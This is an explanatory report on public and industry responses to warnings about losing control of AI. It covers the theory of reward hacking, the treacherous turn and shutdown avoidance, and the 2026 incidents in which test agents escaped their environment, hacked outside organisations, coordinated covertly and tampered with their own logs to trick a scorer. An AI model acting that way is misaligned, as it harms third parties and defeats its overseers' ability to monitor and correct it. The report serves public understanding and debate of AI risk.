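# Whether warnings about losing control of AI are taken seriously by the public and by AI company leaders

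## What the warnings say and what it would mean to take them seriously

Losing control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that people would one day lose control to thinking machines. Within ten years another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that such machines would pursue their own objectives and that nobody would be able to stop them, according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

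Since about 2014, the idea that people could lose control of AI has grown from speculation into a public campaign backed by research institutes and petitions. The heads of several companies that build the most capable systems now say they share the worry. How many people believe the warning, how strongly they believe it, and whether it changes what they do are separate questions, and opinion on all three changed quickly in 2026.

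### The claim and the argument for it

In September 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman warned the United Nations Security Council that AI could advance faster than people and institutions can monitor it, according to Rai in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. He said this would make it hard to step in when something goes wrong.

The argument for the claim starts with how companies make AI models. Engineers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line, and they reward whatever scores well on a measure that only approximates what they want. Models therefore sometimes score well by satisfying the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, and in a weak system it is mostly a nuisance.

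The wrong goal could do much more harm in a more capable system. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer interruptions, so such a system would have a reason to gain influence, avoid shutdown and behave well in tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems to share its developers' aims during training but reveals other priorities once it is deployed and capable enough. The chapter adds that self-improvement, where AI helps build better AI, could bring jumps in capability that outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the result.

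The last step in the argument is that engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it, but nobody could apply the lesson after a permanent loss of control. The argument doesn't depend on the machine being conscious or malicious.

The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Reward hacking is a familiar problem that companies deal with daily. The case for strategic resistance to correction rests more on theory and early signs, and the final, irreversible step is a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet. A reader can accept the early steps without accepting the later ones, and much of the disagreement is about which steps to accept. Two open questions are whether trained systems will hold stable goals over long periods and whether the tools for monitoring and stopping them will improve as fast as the systems do. ABC11 reported in September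 2026 that experts have no consensus on the likelihood of a catastrophe and no widely accepted estimate of when one might come.

Loss of control is easy to confuse with other complaints about AI. Grey and Segerie sort the risks by who or what bears the main responsibility. In cases of misuse, people are responsible. A criminal might ask a model for help with a virus or a cyberattack, and the model may work exactly as its makers designed it. Grey and Segerie call job loss a systemic risk, which can arise even if every system does what its owner wants. They place bias, for instance in a program that screens job applicants, among the individual and local harms. Such a program may well act against its makers' intentions, but the makers can find the fault and withdraw the program, which they could no longer do under loss of control.

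Grey and Segerie acknowledge that the categories overlap. The distinction still matters when measuring belief, because someone who tells a pollster they are worried about AI may be thinking of layoffs or faked videos rather than loss of control.

Loss of control is also different from existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. People could lose control of an AI system and suffer harm far short of extinction. A terrorist could also threaten everyone with a pathogen designed by an AI that fully followed its instructions.

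### The people behind the warnings

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, institutes and campaigners who work mainly on preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It includes the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the Future of Life Institute, which AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) describes as a US-based group that campaigns against the dangers of AI. It also includes METR and Redwood Research, which study how AI systems behave. Some members are safety advocates, who publicly press for stronger limits, while others only do research. The community overlaps with the industry. Victoria Krakovna, for example, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, when she signed the institute's best-known letter.

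The modern run of public warnings began in 2014, when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if AI came to far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. That October Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. These famous individuals were warning about machines that did not exist, and they asked little of anyone in particular.

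The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. They quoted OpenAI's own remark that at some point developers might need to limit how fast they scale up, and said that point had come.

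The institute published the letter on 22 March 2023 and had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Musk signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, signed too. The institute's list of prominent signatories does not include Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The letter raised propaganda and the automation of jobs alongside the loss of control of civilisation, so it is hard to tell from a signature which of these a person feared.

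Two months later those three men did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. It is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center released it on 30 May 2023, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported, with a preamble explaining that a short text would make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. Other signatories from the top of the industry included Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Meta executives were notably absent, according to the announcement post *Statement on AI Extinction*.

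The sentence is broad because it leaves things out. It gives no cause for the extinction, so a signatory might have been thinking mainly of engineered pandemics. It mentions no rule and nothing that anyone would have to give up. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that industry and governments must confront the threat to human existence while also dealing with immediate problems such as misinformation. But a company could sign the sentence without changing anything it did.

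On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which demands much more than the six-month pause the institute called for in 2023. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition would have no fixed end date.

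More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities were on the list at its release, and the Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The center is not a neutral judge, but the names support its claim. The institute said the signatories included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as two company executives, Mostaque and Peng Zhang, but it did not name the head of any of those four companies.

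The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the one text that required nothing of them. This doesn't show that they doubted the danger, since a company head may think the danger real and a particular pause badly designed, for instance because it would bind only the firms willing to obey it. Still, their signatures are evidence of little beyond what they were prepared to say in 2023. People inside the industry have issued more warnings since then, including an employees' letter in July 2026 and Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

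### The incidents of summer 2026

By the time of that essay, people giving the warnings could cite actual events. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into its systems. It did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents, and it said so publicly the next day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes this sequence and the later findings. The agents had been taking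 a cybersecurity test in what was supposed to be a sealed environment, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. METR and Redwood Research, which examined the week of the attack at OpenAI's request, found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main purpose was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

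Other companies then looked at their own records. Within days Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). These cases come from OpenAI's own reports and are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK covered the filing (*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. He also said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously, has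 published detailed reports and has strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The Hugging Face attack meets about half of the definition of loss of control. The agents acted against their developers' intentions, and OpenAI did not know for roughly a week. But Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it and changed its systems. Some observers also noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. "Lost control" in the lawsuit therefore means something weaker than the outcome the safety community fears. The episode does support the early part of the argument, about reward hacking by capable systems. It also involved some concealment, as METR and Redwood found that the agents had tampered with the logs of their own actions. One of the investigators,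 writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and speculated that it could be the last one people will get.

### Four ways of taking a warning seriously

Taking these warnings seriously can mean at least four things, each with a different kind of evidence.

1. Belief: the person thinks the risk is real. Polls measure this as stated concern, the worry a person reports when a pollster asks about a named risk. It comes in degrees, since a one per cent chance and a fifty per cent chance are both "real".
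2. Ranking: the person puts the risk above other concerns. The evidence is what people name unprompted, place high on a list or vote on.
3. Rules: the person supports binding limits meant to reduce the risk, such as a licence, a pause or a ban.
4. Cost: the person gives something up to reduce the risk. For a company this means money, speed or market position. A private citizen might pay more for a product, drop a subscription or let the issue decide a vote.

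Suppose a nurse tells a pollster that she is very concerned about AI escaping human control. Asked which problem facing the country matters most, she names the price of food and then health care. She opposes a law to slow AI down because she expects the big companies to write it for their own benefit. She uses a chatbot every day, would not pay extra for a safer one, and will vote on other issues. She passes the first test and fails the other three. Her answers could still be honest and consistent if, for example, she puts the chance of disaster at two per cent and thinks that nothing she does could change it.

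Whether two per cent should move her further up the list is disputed. Some researchers argue that preventing even an unlikely existential catastrophe deserves priority alongside present harms, because such a catastrophe allows no second try. Grey and Segerie note that people disagree about the right balance.

Passing a more demanding test also does not prove that someone passes the less demanding ones. A truck driver may want strict limits on AI because he fears for his job, and think talk of runaway machines is nonsense. A company may delay a model because its lawyers are nervous. Costly action and support for rules are therefore evidence about how seriously people take loss of control only when the reason behind them is known, or at least probable.

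Failure on the fourth test is ambiguous too. The head of a company may sincerely believe in the danger and also believe that if his company stopped, a less careful rival would take its place. An insincere one would give the same explanation. Either can easily sign another statement, so a delayed product or a forgone contract is better evidence of what a company believes.

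## Safety advocates and lab employees who say the warnings are heard but not heeded

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that everyone will die if any group builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, however good the builder's intentions. Company heads who say that a less careful rival would take their place assume that a careful builder would get a better result, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

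### Why a careful builder would not help

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can tell from the billions of numbers inside a trained model what it will pursue in new conditions. They compare training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners that taste like sugar and provide almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a system trained to be helpful would likewise acquire drives that lead to helpful behaviour during training but not once the system has more options.

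A superintelligence with such drives would have its own uses for the energy and materials that people need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would win, just as a novice playing a chess engine can't predict its moves but can predict that he will lose. The builders would also get only one attempt at controlling it, because every earlier test would involve a system too weak to take over.

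If this is right, the outcome is the same whoever wins the race, and a leader who joins it on the reasoning "better us than them" only makes that outcome come sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty that halts the work everywhere, with monitoring of advanced chips and states willing to enforce it. On their view, a leader who believes his own warnings should campaign for that treaty.

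This argument relies heavily on an analogy with evolution, but engineers constantly test and retrain models, whereas evolution couldn't inspect its products or foresee where they would go wrong. Some people who share the fear are less certain. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, thinks technical work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) is going better than expected. He still puts his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, at 25 per cent, according to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, is more pessimistic about the methods. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said no single current approach has better than even odds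 of letting people control superintelligence.

A more practical objection to the treaty is that it wouldn't work. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, which reviewed the book, one reader called it a non-starter to ask every big player not to begin. Another wouldn't trust any country's promise not to do the research in secret. These doubts don't make AI any less dangerous, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, the difficulty of a treaty is a reason to despair but doesn't justify building the AI.

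### Racing to good practice and to superintelligence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticizes Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful AI company. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the second part of his essay on pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported.

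In his December reply, Mowshowitz supports much of this, including audits of the risk assessments and freedom for American states to pass stricter laws. But he attacks the strategy behind it, which Anthropic calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic aims to show that responsible practice is possible and let competition push other companies to copy it. Amodei gives recruitment as an example. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice won them over, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

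Mowshowitz accepts that this works, but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to move faster. That trade-off might be worthwhile if Anthropic's standard of good practice were high enough to keep superintelligence under control. Mowshowitz thinks it is "woefully inadequate", in which case rivals who match it will reach superintelligence sooner and still be unable to control it. He adds that, by Amodei's own admission, a company can set a good example while in second place.

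OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, which is some evidence that good practice spreads. Whether Anthropic sped up OpenAI and Google is much harder to check, because nobody can observe how fast they would have moved without it, and both had plenty of other reasons to hurry. But Mowshowitz's point about second place doesn't depend on the answer, and it puts the burden on Anthropic to explain why it has to be at the front.

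He also doubts that the proposed rules would have much effect. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little, and he says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for a California law and another for its own use. He reports that evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access they were promised, because the companies have intellectual property to hide. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find that out.

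Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the essay and said Anthropic now has to be judged on its actions. According to Common Dreams, he noted that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, a draft from October 2026. Rob Wiblin explains in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the draft would let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The order would lapse after 45 days.

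Amodei has answered similar criticism by listing sacrifices Anthropic has made, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting export controls. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these sacrifices were substantial. The draft bill is still awkward for Amodei, because a company that wanted outsiders to be able to stop it would be unlikely to have made that so difficult.

### What 1,386 employees asked for

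In July 2026, 1,386 employees of companies that train the most capable AI models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

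The request wouldn't slow anything down by itself, but would give the signatories the means they want to slow down later if necessary. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* nevertheless described the letter as a call for a slowdown. Safety researcher Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, is closer to the text when he compares pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to refusing to bolt a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can switch it off. Mowshowitz thinks most signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, and fear only the extreme acceleration that might come when AI builds AI.

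The employees who signed include some very senior people. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed. So did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added a comment that the effort has to be international and could make things worse if done badly. Many of these people could slow their own projects to some degree, but according to the letter, competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

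Some less senior people at the labs are blunter. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world is in a deadly race and must coordinate to slow it for people to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

### The people who left, and the colleagues who agreed

Jacob Coxon gave up more than the letter's signatories, who sacrificed little by signing it. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He therefore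 no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation, which directly answers the suspicion that talk of doom is a way to advertise the product.

Coxon also wrote that many of his former bosses choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). In the rest of the thread, which Dalmacija Danas printed in Croatian in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he compared his two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they were caught in a race to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

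Several current employees of the AI companies backed Coxon within a day or so, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Anna Wang called Coxon's view common among her peers. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a one per cent better chance of survival. *The AI Apocalypse?* asks whether he would still do so once the company's planned share sale brought in billions.

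A resignation is stronger evidence of a person's concern than a post, but only of the concern that made them resign. Turner left Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn because he thought the companies weren't nearly careful enough, though he isn't especially worried about extinction. Jan Leike quit OpenAI over safety in 2024 but stayed in the industry, and the July 2026 letter lists him as an Anthropic employee.

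After Coxon's departure, Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with him, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had recorded 22 interviews, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety staff are over-represented.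 The series shows that some experienced insiders hold these views on the record, but not how many of their colleagues share them.

Axios reported in November 2026, in an article PJ Media quotes at length, that some insiders think the problem of controlling the most advanced models is fixable, while others say companies should stop training new ones entirely. One researcher argued that models smarter than humans will be able to trick us, and that many existing safeguards will then stop working. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would reduce misuse by outsiders but do little about the danger Coxon described, because AI would still be helping to build its successors inside the company.

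### A ban, a delay or a brake for later

These critics propose different measures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, allies in Congress, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 and doesn't think anyone can prevent it for good, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He reasons that if China stole them halfway through a period of rapid self-improvement, an American company that saw its models going wrong could no longer risk slowing down. Coxon hopes for agreements between companies, and thinks that preventing a global race might require a sacrifice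 as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

The 1,386 signatures can't be counted as votes for a ban, since Amodei signed the July letter and four months later still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Some advocates regard his middle course as worse than useless. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell what a new model might become able to do. They say case-by-case approval could therefore lead to regulatory capture, with rules that serve the companies they were meant to restrain and give dangerous work official approval, as Common Dreams reported.

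### How much depends on the size of the risk

The case for a permanent ban depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is to cause disaster. If disaster is nearly certain, no benefit could justify building it, but if the chance is one in a hundred, a ban has to be weighed against the cures and wealth it would postpone and the chance that somebody violates it. Mowshowitz's objection to the two races also depends on how likely disaster is, since a modest standard of care might be enough if the danger is small.

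Even small odds matter, however, because with about eight billion people alive, a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of eight million lives, before counting future generations. But nobody has a tested method for estimating such odds. Hubinger, Turner and Irving know the field well, yet their estimates range from just over 10 per cent to about 50 per cent. Estimates this imprecise can justify caution, but they are a poor basis for choosing between a 90-day wait and a delay until 2040.

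Critics don't need their own estimate of the risk to argue that AI leaders fail to act on their warnings, because they can use the leaders' figures. Amodei, for instance, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25 per cent, according to NDTV. Even a reader who thinks the true figure is tiny can ask why he keeps building AI when he believes this. His conduct needs a defence, though that doesn't show the danger is real.

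Other complaints would hold even if extinction were impossible, including Robinson's, since careless testing can harm outsiders without threatening humanity. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits says the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). Anthropic first attributed its break-ins mainly to operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it also blamed its models' biased reasoning and recklessness, which brought its account partway towards that of the alarmed researchers. Either explanation is a good reason to want sealed test environments and inspectors whom the company doesn't control. The objection to Anthropic's draft bill would also hold, because a government that can't promptly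 stop a dangerous model is a problem whether the danger is a takeover or a cyberattack.

### The case for staying

Nanda told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. This is the best reply from inside the labs, because if he resigned, the company would keep building AI with one fewer person trying to make it safe. Much safety research also needs access to the newest models, which outsiders often lack. Staff who stay also have some power over their employers. Wiblin argues that companies fear their employees concluding that they are the bad guys, because the companies need those employees and others like them.

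The reply is a better reason to stay in some jobs than in others. Nanda works on safety, whereas Coxon's work on pretraining made models more capable, so Coxon couldn't have said the same about staying. Even good safety research can help a company release its next model sooner. The reply is also a better defense of an employee, who can't stop the company, than of the people who can. According to Smartmania, Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem, and that they could simply stop on their own.

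## Company leaders who say the danger is real and keep building

Irving's claim that companies could simply stop is a challenge to the people who run them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in 2024, have all said publicly that people could lose control of AI, yet all five have spent years building it. They usually defend this by saying that one company's absence would change little, and since September 2026 several have added that the whole field should slow down together.

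### The record before 2026

Altman's statements have varied the most. In February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read him that line and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and he answered about jobs. He said that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", but only after another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, remarked that Altman hadn't named his worst fear. He did ask for a federal agency to license the most capable models.

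Later that month, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever explained in *Governance of superintelligence* why OpenAI wouldn't refuse to build superintelligence. They wrote that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". Because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders rises, they argued, a halt would need something like global surveillance, and even that might fail.

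By 2025 Altman sounded much more relaxed. In May he told senators that a European-style system of prior government approval would be "disastrous", which is hard to reconcile with his request for licences two years before. In his June essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that the approach to superintelligence was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He still listed alignment as a problem to solve, but in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* Mowshowitz thought Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine.

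Amodei's position has been steadier. In his *Written Testimony* to the Senate in July 2023, he said Anthropic aimed to "lead by example" in making AI safer and more controllable, a strategy he still defends. That year he put the chance of disaster at 10 to 25 per cent, and at an Axios event in September 2025 he settled on 25. In his January 2026 essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei had ruled out most strong action by saying that others would go ahead regardless.

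Musk announced xAI less than four months after he signed the pause letter of March 2023. In 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10 to 20 per cent. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025 he said AI would most likely turn out well, and that if it didn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

Hassabis won't give a figure for the risk but says it isn't zero. Suleyman's 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*, is about whether people can contain powerful technologies. When he set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025, he proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning capable systems that stay within set limits and don't get broad autonomy.

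The percentages measure different things. Musk was talking about the end of humanity, while Amodei's "really, really badly" could include a disaster that people cause with an AI system that follows their instructions. Neither man has shown how he arrived at his number. But by giving these figures, both showed that they regard the danger as far too large to ignore, and neither can easily say later that nobody could have known.

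### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei's policy position began to change before the summer's incidents. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on modest measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls because little else seemed possible, and that these measures were no longer enough. He now wanted mandatory testing of advanced models for several dangers, including loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

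In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with less and less human involvement. He had signed the July letter, which warned where this could lead. He now said that recursive self-improvement had started across the industry and had drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

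Amodei's second reason is the Hugging Face attack, which he thinks people dismiss too easily because it did little damage. He argues that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could have been catastrophic. He warned that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that he attributed Anthropic's own, milder incidents partly to poor filtering of broken training environments.

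The first reason has some outside support. METR found that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier and named AI's help with development as one cause, according to Business Standard. The botnet warning is a forecast with no published calculation behind it, though its September 2027 deadline makes it possible to check.

Amodei says he didn't support a pause in 2023 because nobody could have used the time. Models were too weak to deceive or carry out cyberattacks, he argues, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can see what actually goes wrong in current models, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is reasonable for alignment experiments, but he also wants the extra time for public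 deliberation, which would have been just as possible in 2023. So would work on security or on ways to verify an agreement.

He proposes three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and Anthropic could remove sensitive details from their reports but couldn't delete a finding for being unfavourable.
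2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The US government would have to exempt them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
3. Democracies negotiate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

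Only the first step, letting outside evaluators watch the work, binds Anthropic without agreement from others, and Infobae pointed out that being watched doesn't slow the company down. The third step, a speed limit on self-improvement, would be hard to verify. Amodei compares it to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objected that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks from outside exactly like one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building are one of the few ways to check such a limit, which makes the first step more useful than it seems. It is much harder, though, to imagine China and the United States admitting each other's evaluators.

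### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, after Anthropic had sold shares to the public, Amodei (2026) turned part of this plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so it is not fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. He says people can make the risk "very small" with the right choices. His 25 per cent must therefore mean something like the chance of disaster given the choices he expects people to make, which he is trying to change.

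He still rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first reason disappears if everybody pauses, so he would presumably oppose even a pause that China joined, although, as Mowshowitz noted, he never quite says so.

These are the five principles, with details from InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026):

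1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the dangers of training a model and using it internally as well as those of releasing it.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders carry out compulsory tests.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires the inside access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised voluntarily.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable new model to improve future ones.
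5. **Pacing.** The authorities can block a model's training or use if its capabilities pass set thresholds and its safeguards haven't improved to match.

Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that obeyed it could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Amodei also wants to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad. He reasons that a longer American lead would give American companies more time to be careful. But these restrictions could also convince Beijing that talk of safety is a way to hold China back, which would make his third step harder.

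The fifth principle matters most for loss of control because it is the only one that ties further progress directly to better safeguards. It also depends more than the others on numbers that don't exist yet. Business Standard noted that there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor.

Anthropic has adopted a trial version of the fourth principle, with a wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog beside the Grand Canyon, when he wants it to stop. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capability. On that assumption, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days under Anthropic's trial, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18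 months under the proposed law. Amodei says an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, so the proposed law could just about provide that time, but Anthropic's trial can't. Both totals are maximums, because researchers could keep working with older models while they wait.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

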